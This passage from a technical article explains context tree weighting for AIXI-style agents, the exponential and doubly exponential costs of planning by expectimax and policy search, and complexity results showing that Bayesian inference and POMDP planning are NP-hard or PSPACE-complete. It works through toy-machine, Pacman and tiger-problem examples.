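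The algorithm never lists the trees. It keeps the two counts at every node of one large tree of depth $D$, and from the bottom up it computes a weighted probability for each node $n$ with children $n0$ and $n1$:

$$P_w(n) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{KT}(a_n, b_n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D \\[2pt] \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(a_n, b_n) + \tfrac12\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

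The first term covers every tree that has a leaf at $n$, and the second covers every tree that branches there. The product saves computation because each factor is already a sum over all subtrees on its side, and multiplying two sums gives the sum over every pair. In a tree of depth eight, the single multiplication at the root covers nearly all of the $2^{150}$ candidates. Willems and colleagues prove by induction that the value at the root is exactly the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

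A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to the bottom, so the algorithm updates $D + 1$ nodes. At depth eight, it updates nine nodes instead of $2^{150}$ weights. Veness and colleagues describe the computation time as proportional to $\log\log|\mathcal{M}|$. Taking the base-2 logarithm of $2^{150}$ twice gives about 7, close to the depth. These counts treat each arithmetic operation as one step, although Willems and colleagues note that with unlimited precision the numbers need more digits as the sequence grows.

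Kontoyiannis and colleagues extended the method from compression to statistical inference on data with any finite set of symbols. They applied it to a neural recording of about four million samples, allowing a memory of up to 1,500 steps. Even with two symbols, a class of that depth contains more than $2^{2^{1499}}$ trees.

### A context tree for the toy agent

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) adapted the method to agents. Actions become part of the context, but the algorithm neither predicts nor counts them, because the agent chooses them.

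For the toy agent, let $D = 2$, so the context for each percept is two bits, the action just taken and the percept before it. There are five possible trees. One ignores the context, one uses only the action, and three also use the previous percept, either only after a press, only after a wait, or after both actions.

The toy agent waited and got a coin in its first cycle, then pressed and got nothing in its second. Suppose it next presses and gets a coin, waits and gets a coin, and presses and gets nothing. The first cycle is only context for the second, which leaves four percepts to count.

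| Node | Nothing | Coin | KT estimate | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pressed, previous percept a coin | 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| pressed, previous percept nothing | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| waited, previous percept a coin | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| waited, previous percept nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| pressed | 2 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| waited | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| root | 2 | 2 | 3/128 | 11/256 |

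The first four nodes are at the maximum depth, so their weighted probabilities equal their KT estimates. For "pressed", the recursion gives

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac18$$

and for the root it gives

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac3{128} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{11}{256}$$

With only five trees, we can check this by listing them. The tree that ignores the context has prior weight $1/2$ and contributes $3/256$. The other four have prior weight $1/8$ each. The tree that uses only the action contributes $1/256$. Adding the previous percept after presses raises the contribution to $3/256$, adding it after waits leaves it at $1/256$, and adding it after both gives $3/256$. The total is again $11/256$. A tree's posterior probability is its contribution divided by this total, so the tree that ignores the context now has probability $3/11$.

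To predict the next percept, the agent calculates what the root's value would be after each possibility. If it pressed and got a coin, the counts would change at three nodes ("pressed, previous percept nothing", "pressed" and the root), and the root's value would be $27/1024$. Dividing this by the root's current value, $11/256$, gives the chance of a coin after pressing, which is $27/44$, or about 0.614. The same calculation for waiting gives $13/22$, or about 0.591, so an agent with a horizon of one would press.

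### Percepts with several bits

Most percepts take more than one bit to encode. A single context tree can predict the bits one after another, but it may mix up bits with different meanings, such as part of an observation and part of a reward, if the same recent bits precede both. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues avoid this with a factored version that has a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. The tree for the first bit has depth $D$, the tree for the second has depth $D+1$, and so on, so every tree covers the same stretch of history plus the earlier bits of the current percept.

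A candidate environment is now a combination of trees, one for each bit. The number of combinations is the product of the number of possible trees for each bit. But the prior treats the trees as independent, so the mixture over all combinations is the product of the separate mixtures for each bit. The agent can therefore multiply these sums, again without listing every combination.

Let $k = \log_2(|\mathcal{O}||\mathcal{R}|)$ be the number of bits in a percept, where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and rewards. Veness and colleagues give these costs, up to constant factors:

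| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| learning from one new percept | $Dk$ steps |
| generating $m$ percepts of an imagined future | $mDk$ steps |
| undoing the changes made while imagining that future | $mDk$ steps |
| storing the trees after $t$ cycles | at most $tDk$ nodes |

None of the times depends on $t$, so the agent doesn't slow down as it gains experience. When the agent plans with this model, it temporarily adds imagined percepts to its trees. It can remove them by running the updates in reverse, which takes much less computation than rebuilding the trees from the whole history.

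With eight-bit percepts and $D = 32$, the agent updates 292 nodes per cycle. It stores nodes only for contexts that have occurred, so after a million cycles it has at most 292 million, whereas the eight complete trees would have about 2.2 trillion.

### What the trees leave out

The method is fast, but a tree of depth $D$ ignores everything more than $D$ bits back, so it cannot represent an environment in which older events still matter.

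Even the toy machine does not fit exactly, because its mode is hidden. Every past percept carries a little information about the next one, so no fixed number of recent cycles contains all of it. But this information fades. With flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the correlation between the current mode and an earlier one shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per cycle, to about 0.11 after ten cycles. A tree that covers ten cycles would therefore lose little, but it needs a depth of 20 and may have up to a million leaves, and the agent must learn each leaf separately. When the agent knows the machine's probabilities, a forward filter can summarize the history in two numbers.

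The guarantees are correspondingly narrower. Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions converge if the environment is stationary and $n$-Markov and the trees are deep enough to cover the last $n$ cycles. In such an environment, the next percept depends only on those cycles and the current action, by a rule that never changes. Under these conditions, the total expected squared error grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. The total would stay below a fixed limit if the agent had a finite list of candidates that included the true one, but with these trees it can keep growing, because the true leaf probabilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent never finishes estimating them.

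Good predictions do not guarantee good rewards, because an agent may make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough. To argue that the average reward approaches the best possible, Veness and colleagues also assume that the environment is ergodic, which rules out such mistakes. They acknowledge that their argument is not completely rigorous, because the theorem they rely on covers a countable set of candidates, while the KT estimator averages over a continuum.

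Willems and colleagues give a bound that shows how much experience a large tree needs. They measure how many more bits it takes to encode a sequence of length $T$ with the mixture than with the true tree and its true probabilities. Apart from up to two bits lost in the encoding itself, the excess is at most

$$\Gamma(M) + |L|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{T}{|L|} + 1\right)$$

for a true tree $M$ with $|L|$ leaves, provided that $T \ge |L|$. If the true tree has four leaves, all at depth two, and the maximum depth is 20, the excess after 1,000 bits is at most 27 bits. If it has 1,024 leaves, all at depth ten, the description of the tree alone accounts for 2,047 bits, more than the length of the sequence, so the bound is useless at that point. After a million bits it is about 8,200, or less than 1% of the sequence. Veness and colleagues conclude that their agent would need prohibitive amounts of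 experience wherever good prediction requires a large tree, and they do not expect it to cope with real images or sound.

Stationarity matters because the counts include every past observation, however old. Suppose the button breaks after the agent has met some context 500 times, and the chance of a coin there drops from 0.64 to 0.36. The estimate at that leaf will take about another 500 visits to fall below one half. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) reports that *Bayesian context trees* has since led to methods for finding such change points, and also mentions an extension to real-valued data.

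Some of the other limits can be relaxed, with varying drawbacks. Willems and colleagues mention a version with no maximum depth, whose memory use still grows only linearly with the length of the sequence. Veness and colleagues note that its worst-case time per bit grows with the length of the history. They also suggest replacing the last $D$ bits with $D$ yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the agent pressed in the first cycle. This keeps the fast recursion and lets old events affect predictions, but someone has to choose the questions.

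Combining two classes is easy, since a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture and takes only as much computation as the two together. But a richer class can lose the structure that the recursion needs. Veness and colleagues mention three larger classes that Willems and his co-authors developed in later work, for which the time per prediction is exponential in $D$.

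## The cost of the future: how predictions multiply with each step

An agent knows its past actions and percepts, so it has to infer only the hidden states. It knows none of the three for the future, so each further step multiplies the number of possibilities by the number of actions times the number of percepts times the number of hidden states. The agent does not always have to consider every possibility, and how many it must consider depends mainly on whether its plan can react to what happens.

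### The full predictive table

The predictive factor gives the probability of every combination of future hidden states and percepts, for every planned sequence of actions. Let $|X|$ be the number of possible percepts. For a plan of $h$ cycles, Biehl and colleagues count

$$|A|^h\,|S|^h\,|X|^h$$

entries. For the toy agent each cycle multiplies the table by eight, so at $h = 10$ it has $8^{10}$ entries, or about 1.07 billion. That is also the number of hidden paths behind the toy agent after 29 cycles. The count is for a single starting mode and a single value of $\theta$. The toy agent has four combinations of button and mode to consider, so it would need four such tables.

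The rule that generates the table is small:

$$p(e_{t:T}, s_{t:T} \mid a_{t:T}, s_{t-1}, \theta) = \prod_{k=t}^{T} p(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k, \theta)\,p(e_k \mid s_k, \theta)$$

For a given type of button, the toy machine has eight transition probabilities and four percept probabilities. Each entry in the ten-step table is a product of 20 factors taken from these 12 numbers, so the agent can compute an entry when it needs one and has no reason to store the table. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps when a calculation has to go through all the entries, for example to add them up.

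### Predictions that need no table

Many calculations don't have to. Suppose the agent knows the parameters and has settled on a plan. Put the probabilities of the current hidden states in a vector $b$, and the transition probabilities for action $a$ in a matrix $B(a)$. Biehl and colleagues show that the probabilities of the hidden states in cycle $k$ are then

$$B(a_k)\cdots B(a_{t+1})\,B(a_t)\,b$$

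and one more matrix product turns these into the probabilities of the percepts. Each extra cycle takes about $|S|^2$ multiplications, as in the forward filter.

For example, suppose the toy agent knows that the button is live and the machine is in the bad mode, and it plans to press, wait and press. The probability of the good mode is 0.9 after the first press, 0.82 after the wait and 0.244 after the second press. The chances of a coin at these steps are 0.74, 0.692 and 0.346, which add up to 1.78 expected coins. The agent can add them because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the percepts depend on each other. This calculation takes three short updates, whereas the joint distribution for the same plan has 64 entries.

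An unknown parameter makes this harder. In the version of the toy agent where $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a press flips the mode with an average probability of 1/2. If the agent built its matrices from that average, it would conclude that two presses return the machine to its original mode with probability 1/2. But both presses share the same unknown $\theta$, so the correct probability is the average of $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$, which is 2/3. The agent has to average over $\theta$ after multiplying the matrices, so it must keep track of counts in the imagined future as it did for the past.

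Some goals also depend on the joint distribution itself. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent values a plan by how much it would learn about the parameters from the resulting percepts. What it would learn from a whole sequence is not the sum of what it would learn from each percept alone, so it must consider all $|X|^h$ sequences for each plan. Biehl and colleagues note that work on active inference usually approximates such a quantity with a sum over individual cycles.

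### The expectimax tree

Because expectimax lets each action depend on the percepts before it, it has to follow every combination of actions and percepts separately. Veness and colleagues give the time for the straightforward calculation as proportional to

$$(|A|\,|X|)^h$$

The number of hidden states does not appear in this formula because the mixture $\xi$ has already averaged over them. With a horizon of ten, the toy agent's tree has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, leaves, about a thousandth of the number of entries in the predictive table. A computer that evaluated a billion leaves per second would take about a millisecond for this tree, 18 minutes for a horizon of 20, and 37 years for a horizon of 30.

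Each prediction also takes computation. The agent has to update its mixture along every branch of the tree, because it would have learned something different in each imagined future. The total work therefore grows with the size of the model class multiplied by the size of the tree. An agent that weighs a million candidates one by one would need a million multiplications at each of the tree's 1.4 million branches, or about 1.4 trillion in total.

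Larger percepts make the tree grow much faster. The largest test problem of Veness and colleagues is a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the player cannot see the whole maze. It has four actions, and each observation consists of 16 bits that describe nearby walls, food and ghosts. With a horizon of only four cycles, the tree has

$$(2^2 \cdot 2^{16})^4 = 2^{72} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{21}$$

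leaves, which would take the same computer 150,000 years. This counts only the observations. The reward takes another eight bits, and if every possible reward code were counted too, there would be $2^{104}$ leaves, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$.

Many of these branches are impossible. Another test problem is tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random, with nine actions, 19,683 possible boards and a horizon of nine. The formula gives $3^{99}$ leaves, or about $1.7 \times 10^{47}$. But the opponent adds one mark at a time, so at most nine boards can follow a given move, and the tree of possible branches has at most $81^9$ leaves, or about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$. An agent that knew the rules could skip the impossible branches, but one that learns with context trees can skip them only by approximating, because the KT estimator never gives any percept a probability of exactly zero.

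The agent also has to repeat most of the search in every cycle. After it acts and receives a percept, it can keep the part of the tree that continues from there, which has 349,525 nodes for the toy agent. But to look ten cycles ahead again, it must add a new bottom layer of 1,048,576 leaves. That layer makes up about three quarters of the tree, so keeping the rest saves only about a quarter of the computation.

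### Why the branches do not merge

In a Markov decision process, planning takes far less time. If the toy agent knew $\theta$ and could see the mode, it could use backward induction, which starts from the last cycle and works back to the present. For each mode, it would compute the best expected reward with one cycle left, then use those two numbers to find the best with two cycles left, and so on. Ten cycles would take 80 terms (10 cycles × 2 modes × 2 actions × 2 possible next modes). A million different futures pass through these modes, but the agent wouldn't have to evaluate each one separately, because any two that reach the same mode in the same cycle have the same best expected reward from then on.

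For a history-based agent, each node of the tree is a different history. Veness and colleagues point out that the agent's problem is formally a Markov decision process if each history counts as a state. This is useful in proofs but does not shorten the calculation, because the process has as many states as the tree has nodes.

To merge two branches, the agent would need to know that they have the same prospects. A reliable sign of this is that both lead to the same posterior, but usually they do not. Suppose the toy agent, at the very start, imagines waiting once and pressing once and getting a coin each time. The order matters:

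| Imagined history | Probability that the button is live | Chance of a coin if it presses next | Chance of a coin if it waits next |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait, coin, press, coin | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| press, coin, wait, coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.701 |

In the first history, the initial coin makes it more likely that the machine is in the good mode, so the coin after the press is evidence that the button is dead. In the second, the agent presses before it knows anything about the mode, so it learns nothing about the button from the result. Both histories contain the same two actions with the same results, but the agent would make different predictions about its next press.

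The same problem arises when the agent knows $\theta$ but cannot see the mode. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes an active inference agent that plans by tree search, and compares the agent's recursion with the Bellman equation, the formula behind backward induction. The recursion has the same form but uses functions of probability distributions over states instead of functions of states. The toy machine has only two modes, but the probability of the good mode can take a great many values, depending on the history.

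Branches sometimes merge because different histories can lead to the same posterior. The toy agent's first action does not affect its posterior, so the 16 possible histories of two cycles lead to only eight posteriors. In a deterministic environment, merging can remove the exponential growth. For example, suppose a toy machine pays a coin exactly when it is in the good mode, never flips on its own, and always flips when the agent presses a live button. The agent's first percept reveals the mode, and its next press reveals whether the button is live. However far ahead the agent looks, it can reach only seven posteriors: the initial one, two in which it knows only the mode, and four in which it knows both the mode and whether the button is live. Backward induction over ten cycles then involves at most 280 branches.

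*Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (2023) quotes a bound that Littman proved in 1996. If the environment is deterministic and has $|S|$ hidden states, the agent can reach at most $(1+|S|)^{|S|}$ posteriors, however long it plans for. If the hidden states are the four combinations of button and mode, the limit is 625. The paper adds that any finite random environment can be rewritten as a deterministic one by making future random events part of the initial hidden state, but this does not help much because it adds so many hidden states. Each cycle of the original toy machine involves two random events with two outcomes each, so a ten-cycle version would have $4^{11}$ hidden states, about 4.2 million, and the bound would have about 28 million digits.

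Another exception is an $n$-Markov environment, where the next percept depends only on the current action and the last $n$ cycles. Veness and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a Markov decision process whose states are the possible contents of those $n$ cycles. With two actions, two percepts and $n = 2$, there are 16 states, and planning ten cycles ahead requires evaluating 640 branches. But the agent can merge branches that reach the same state only if it knows the environment's probabilities. While it is still learning them, two branches that agree on the last two cycles can contain different counts from earlier cycles, and so lead to different predictions.

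### Fixed plans and policies

An agent can avoid branching on percepts by considering only fixed sequences of actions, but the number of sequences, $|A|^h$, still grows exponentially with the horizon $h$. The toy agent has 1,024 plans of ten cycles, and in Pacman there are 256 plans of four. Active inference agents traditionally plan this way, and in that literature a "policy" usually means a fixed sequence of actions. In *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (Biehl, 2018), the agent goes through the possible sequences one at a time and computes a separate posterior for each. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) describes the time and memory needed to assign a prior to every policy up to the horizon as exponential.

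In reinforcement learning, a policy can react to percepts. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) represents one as a tree in which each node specifies an action and each branch corresponds to a percept. A policy for $h$ cycles has $1 + |X| + \dots + |X|^{h-1}$ nodes, so there are

$$|A|^{\frac{|X|^h - 1}{|X| - 1}}$$

policies. This growth is doubly exponential. With two actions and two percepts, there are 2 policies for one cycle, 8 for two, 128 for three and $2^{1023}$, or about $9 \times 10^{307}$, for ten. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every conceivable history of actions and observations, which gives an even larger number, $2^{349{,}525}$ for the same ten cycles. The difference comes from histories that the policy would never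 produce, such as one that begins with a press when the policy says to wait first.

Even a single policy can be too large to write down. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), when the state is hidden, the best policy typically depends on the entire history, and describing it can take exponential space.

An agent that reacts to its percepts can often earn much more than one that follows a fixed plan. Suppose the toy agent knows that the button is live but doesn't know which mode the machine is in. As long as the agent ignores the percepts, the two modes remain equally likely whatever it does, so each of the 1,024 fixed plans yields exactly 5 expected coins over ten cycles. The agent does better with a simple policy of waiting after a coin and pressing after nothing. The first cycle still yields half a coin on average, but the machine is then in the good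 mode with probability 0.74 in every later cycle, which raises the expected total to about 6.3 coins.

An agent that scores fixed plans does not have to follow its chosen plan to the end. The agent of Biehl and colleagues performs only the first action, then plans again with the new percept. In the example above, this would be enough for it to wait after a coin and press after nothing. But replanning cannot help if the agent never takes the action that would give it useful information.

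The tiger problem shows how this can happen. In the version that Veness and colleagues use, opening the door with the tiger gives a reward of $-100$ and opening the door with the gold gives $10$. Listening gives $-1$ and reveals the correct location of the tiger with probability 0.85. We can add a fourth action, doing nothing, which gives a reward of $0$ and reveals nothing. In a fixed plan, the door must be chosen in advance and cannot depend on what the agent hears. Opening it therefore yields $-45$ on average, however often the agent listens first, and the best fixed plan is to do nothing. The agent learns nothing, so it makes the same choice in every later cycle and never opens a door.

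With a horizon of three, the best policy is to listen twice, open the safer door if the two reports agree, and otherwise do nothing. Both reports are correct with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225, so the expected reward is

$$-2 + 0.7225 \times 10 - 0.0225 \times 100 = 2.975$$

An active inference agent might listen even if it evaluates only fixed plans, because its objective can value information for its own sake. An agent that maximizes only reward has to consider how it would react to what it hears before it can assign any value to listening.

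### Choosing each reaction separately

To find the best policy, the agent does not have to compare all $9 \times 10^{307}$ of them. Hutter defines his agent in two ways, once as a choice among whole policies and once as expectimax, and proves that they are equivalent. The main step of the proof is an exchange. Suppose the agent receives a percept $e_1$ and then chooses an action $a_2$. Let $f$ be a rule that assigns an action to each percept, and let $V(e_1, a_2)$ be the expected reward in each case, weighted by the probability of $e_1$. Then

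$$\max_{f} \sum_{e_1} V(e_1, f(e_1)) = \sum_{e_1} \max_{a_2} V(e_1, a_2)$$

The action the agent plans to take if it receives a coin doesn't affect what it earns if it receives nothing, so it can choose the best action for each percept separately. In Pacman, there are $4^{65{,}536}$ ways to assign one of four actions to each of the 65,536 observations, a number with more than 39,000 digits. If the agent chooses an action for each observation separately, it evaluates only $4 \times 65{,}536 = 262{,}144$ pairs of actions and observations. Choosing this way at every level of the tree gives expectimax, which is backward induction over histories.

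The exchange removes the list of policies but keeps the sum over percepts. The agent must still find the best action for each history that might occur, and the number of these histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

| What the agent would go through | Number | Toy agent, $h = 10$ | Pacman, $h = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed plans | $\lvert A\rvert^h$ | 1,024 | 256 |
| leaves of the expectimax tree | $(\lvert A\rvert\lvert X\rvert)^h$ | 1.05 million | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
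| entries in the predictive table | $(\lvert A\rvert\lvert X\rvert\lvert S\rvert)^h$ | 1.07 billion | $4.7 \times 10^{261}$ |
| policies | $\lvert A\rvert^{(\lvert X\rvert^h-1)/(\lvert X\rvert-1)}$ | $9 \times 10^{307}$ | $4^{2.8 \times 10^{14}}$ |

The Pacman column again counts only observations. Its third row uses Veness and colleagues' figure of $10^{60}$ underlying states for the game, and shows how much an agent gains by predicting percepts directly from its history.

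If an agent can see the state and knows the transition probabilities, it can merge histories that end in the same state. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that an active inference agent carries out backward induction in a Markov decision process, and is optimal for any finite horizon, if it assumes it will also act well later instead of scoring every fixed sequence of actions.

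With hidden states, backward induction can also plan for all possible posteriors at once, but this brings back the doubly exponential growth. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a method that stores a set of vectors, each giving the expected reward of one policy from every hidden state. To extend the plans by one cycle, the method combines each action with every way of assigning an existing vector to each percept, so $n$ vectors become $|A|\,n^{|X|}$. With two actions and two percepts, the first four cycles give 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 vectors, the same numbers as in the count of policies. The method can discard vectors that are never the best choice for any posterior, and there may be many of these. Expectimax avoids this growth because it plans only from the agent's current posterior, but it has to search again whenever that posterior changes.

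The simplest case is a known deterministic environment, where only one percept can follow each action, so the best fixed plan is as good as the best policy. Hutter calls the problem trivial under this assumption, since the agent could in principle examine every possible behaviour in advance. But the tree still has $|A|^h$ leaves, which is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for two actions and a horizon of 100. The search is therefore exponential in the horizon even with no uncertainty about the percepts, unless different sequences of actions lead to the same state and the agent can recognise that they do.

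## What complexity theory proves

The counts in the last three sections apply only to particular methods. A better method may need far fewer steps, as the forward filter and context tree weighting do, so the size of the expectimax tree does not prove that planning takes exponential time. A proof would have to show that every possible planning program takes that long, which complexity theorists can rarely do directly. They can instead show that a fast method for the agent's problem would also give a fast method for famous problems for which nobody has found one in decades of trying.

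### Translating one problem into another

The best-known of these problems is 3SAT. The input is a formula made up of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes every clause true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible settings, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Suppose a deterministic environment lasts $n$ cycles and has two actions, "true" and "false". It treats the agent's actions as values for the $n$ variables of a 3SAT formula and gives a reward of 1 in the last cycle if they satisfy the formula. The agent knows how the environment works, including the formula. Its best plan earns 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 otherwise, so a fast planner would also solve 3SAT fast. Planning is therefore NP-hard even when the environment is known and deterministic,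 the case Hutter calls trivial.

Theorists call such a translation a reduction, and use it to sort problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that some program solves in time polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- #P contains the problems of counting the solutions that such a check accepts.
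- PSPACE contains the problems that some program solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP, also written EXPTIME, contains the problems that some program solves in exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. For example, 3SAT is complete for NP. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) point out in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that P and EXP are known to differ, while P and PSPACE might still be equal. An EXP-hard problem is therefore certainly intractable, while a PSPACE-hard problem only appears to be.

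### Exact inference

A Bayesian network is a diagram of random variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. The forward filter works on a simple network, a chain of hidden states with a percept attached to each.

Such a network can also encode a formula. Each of the formula's $n$ variables becomes a fair coin, and each clause becomes a node that is true when the coins satisfy it. Further nodes combine the clauses, two at a time, into a final node that is true when every clause is true. If $N$ assignments satisfy the formula, the final node is true with probability $N/2^n$. For example, the formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)" is true when $x$ and $y$ differ, which they do in two of the four assignments, so the probability is 1/2.

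A program that can decide whether this probability is zero can solve 3SAT, so exact inference is NP-hard. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* credits this theorem to Cooper (1990). A program that can compute the probability exactly can count the solutions, so exact inference is also #P-hard, as Roth showed in 1996.

The difficulty of computing the posterior over hidden states depends on how the agent's model describes them. If the model lists the states in a table, the forward filter runs in time polynomial in the size of the table. If it describes each state by $n$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^n$ states. Then, even after a single percept that reveals whether the features satisfy a formula, no method can compute the posterior in time polynomial in $n$ for every such model unless P = NP. These reductions do not cover the uninformed toy agent, which has a small table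 with unknown probabilities, so they leave open whether the exponent in its running time must grow with the number of hidden states.

### Approximate inference

The probability of the final node is easy to approximate if a small absolute error is acceptable. The program tosses the coins 10,000 times and calculates the fraction of runs in which the node comes out true, which is usually within 0.01 of the exact probability. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains more generally that some distributions are easy to sample from even though, under standard assumptions, their probabilities are infeasible to compute.

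An agent, however, needs probabilities given what it has observed. Add one more coin, $z$, and a node that is true in two cases: when $z$ is heads and the formula holds, or when $z$ is tails and all the other coins are heads. Suppose the agent learns that this node is true. There are $N$ ways for that to happen with $z$ heads and one with $z$ tails, so

$$P(z = \text{heads} \mid \text{node true}) = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

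This probability is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. Any estimate with an error below 1/4 would therefore show whether a solution exists, so even rough approximation is NP-hard, as Dagum and Luby proved in 1993. Sampling fails here because the observation is so rare. With 100 variables and a single solution, only one run in $2^{100}$ would make the node true, and the program would have to discard the others.

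The same argument applies to a mixture over environments. Each setting of the coins is one candidate, and all candidates have equal prior weight. A candidate's first percept is 1 if the extra node is true, and its second is the value of $z$. Each candidate takes almost no time to run, but after a first percept of 1, the mixture predicts heads with probability $N/(N+1)$. So for some classes with a short description, no quick calculation can replace the long list of candidates unless P = NP. Context tree weighting has a quick calculation because its class has a special structure.

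Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, that approximation alone does not guarantee tractability. They are replying to cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner and often answer this kind of objection by saying that the mind only approximates. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the assignment of true and false to a set of hypotheses that has the highest probability given the observations. Finding this assignment is NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

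Modellers can object that their sampling programs often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues accept this in their letter, but explain that such programs do well on inputs for which the computation is tractable, whereas the model is meant to cover every input. They propose restricting the model to inputs whose structure makes the computation feasible, and justifying the restriction. One such structure is bounded tree width. Tree width is roughly the number of variables that a program must track jointly as it works through the network, and it is 1 for a chain.

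*The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) states that exact inference is tractable when the tree width and the number of values per variable are both bounded. In the toy agent's network, the modes form a chain, and one more variable, the type of button, points to each mode. The tree width is 2 and every variable has two values, so both conditions hold. If $\theta$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the tree width is still 2, but one variable has infinitely many values. The general guarantee then no longer applies, and the agent needs the special method of merging paths with equal counts.

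### Planning as a game against chance

Planning with hidden states is harder still, because the agent has to prepare for every percept it might receive. The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, in which "there is" and "for all" alternate over an ordered list of variables. The problem is to decide whether there is a value of $x_1$ such that, for every value of $x_2$, there is a value of $x_3$, and so on, that makes every clause true. This is like a game in which one player chooses the "there is" variables to satisfy the formula and the other chooses the "for all" variables to prevent it. Deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete.

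Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete too. In outline, the formula becomes a planning problem as follows:

1. The environment picks one clause at random and keeps it hidden.
2. It goes through the variables in order. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable. A fair coin sets each "for all" variable, and the agent sees the result.
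3. At the end, the reward is 0 if the hidden clause is true and $-1$ if it is false.

The agent does not know which clause counts, so it can be sure of avoiding a loss only if it makes every clause true however the coins land. Its best expected reward is 0 if the quantified formula is true and negative otherwise.

If "for all $x$ there is a $y$" precedes the earlier formula, which requires $x$ and $y$ to differ, the agent sees the coin for $x$ before choosing $y$. It can choose the opposite value and never lose. With "there is a $y$ such that for all $x$", the agent must choose $y$ before seeing the coin. The coin matches its choice half the time, which makes one of the two clauses false, and the environment has picked that clause in half of those cases. The best expected reward is therefore $-1/4$.

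The translation stays small because the environment's state only has to record the hidden clause, the current position, the last coin flip and whether the clause is already true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs fewer than 200,000 hidden states. But if coin flips set half the variables, the agent and the environment can produce $2^{100}$ histories. Maximising in expectimax corresponds to the quantifier "there is", and averaging over percepts corresponds to "for all".

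Expectimax also shows that the problem is no harder than PSPACE. A program can search the tree one branch at a time and reuse the memory, so the search takes exponential time but only polynomial memory.

If the agent can see the state, planning is P-complete. Backward induction solves the planning problem in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis conclude that using many parallel processors would probably not make planning much faster. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) extended the classification to many combinations of observability, type of policy and way of describing the environment.

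### How the problem is written down

All these results measure time against the length of the input, so they depend on how the problem is encoded. Lusena and colleagues write a POMDP with $n$ states as one $n \times n$ table of transition probabilities per action, with similar tables for rewards and observations. They allow at most $n$ actions and $n$ bits per number, so the description takes on the order of $n^4$ bits. They set the horizon to $n$. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) also uses tables, and writes the horizon in unary, with one mark per cycle.

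The complexity changes when the horizon is written in binary, because a horizon of a million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 bits in binary. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that planning in a fully observable Markov decision process with a binary horizon is EXPTIME-complete, which settled a question open since 1987. For the toy machine with a visible mode and a known button, backward induction over a million cycles still involves only eight million terms. EXPTIME-completeness describes how the computation grows relative to the length of the input, which here includes only 20 bits for the horizon. Part of the difficulty is that the exact values can need more and more digits as the calculation goes on.

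Describing states by features also makes the input much shorter. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that planning in a fully observable process takes time polynomial in the number of states, but $n$ yes-or-no features produce $2^n$ states. With this encoding, even deterministic planning without observations is PSPACE-complete. Lusena and colleagues prove that for stochastic environments described by features, even approximating the best policy to within a fixed amount is EXP-hard.

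### Approximate planning

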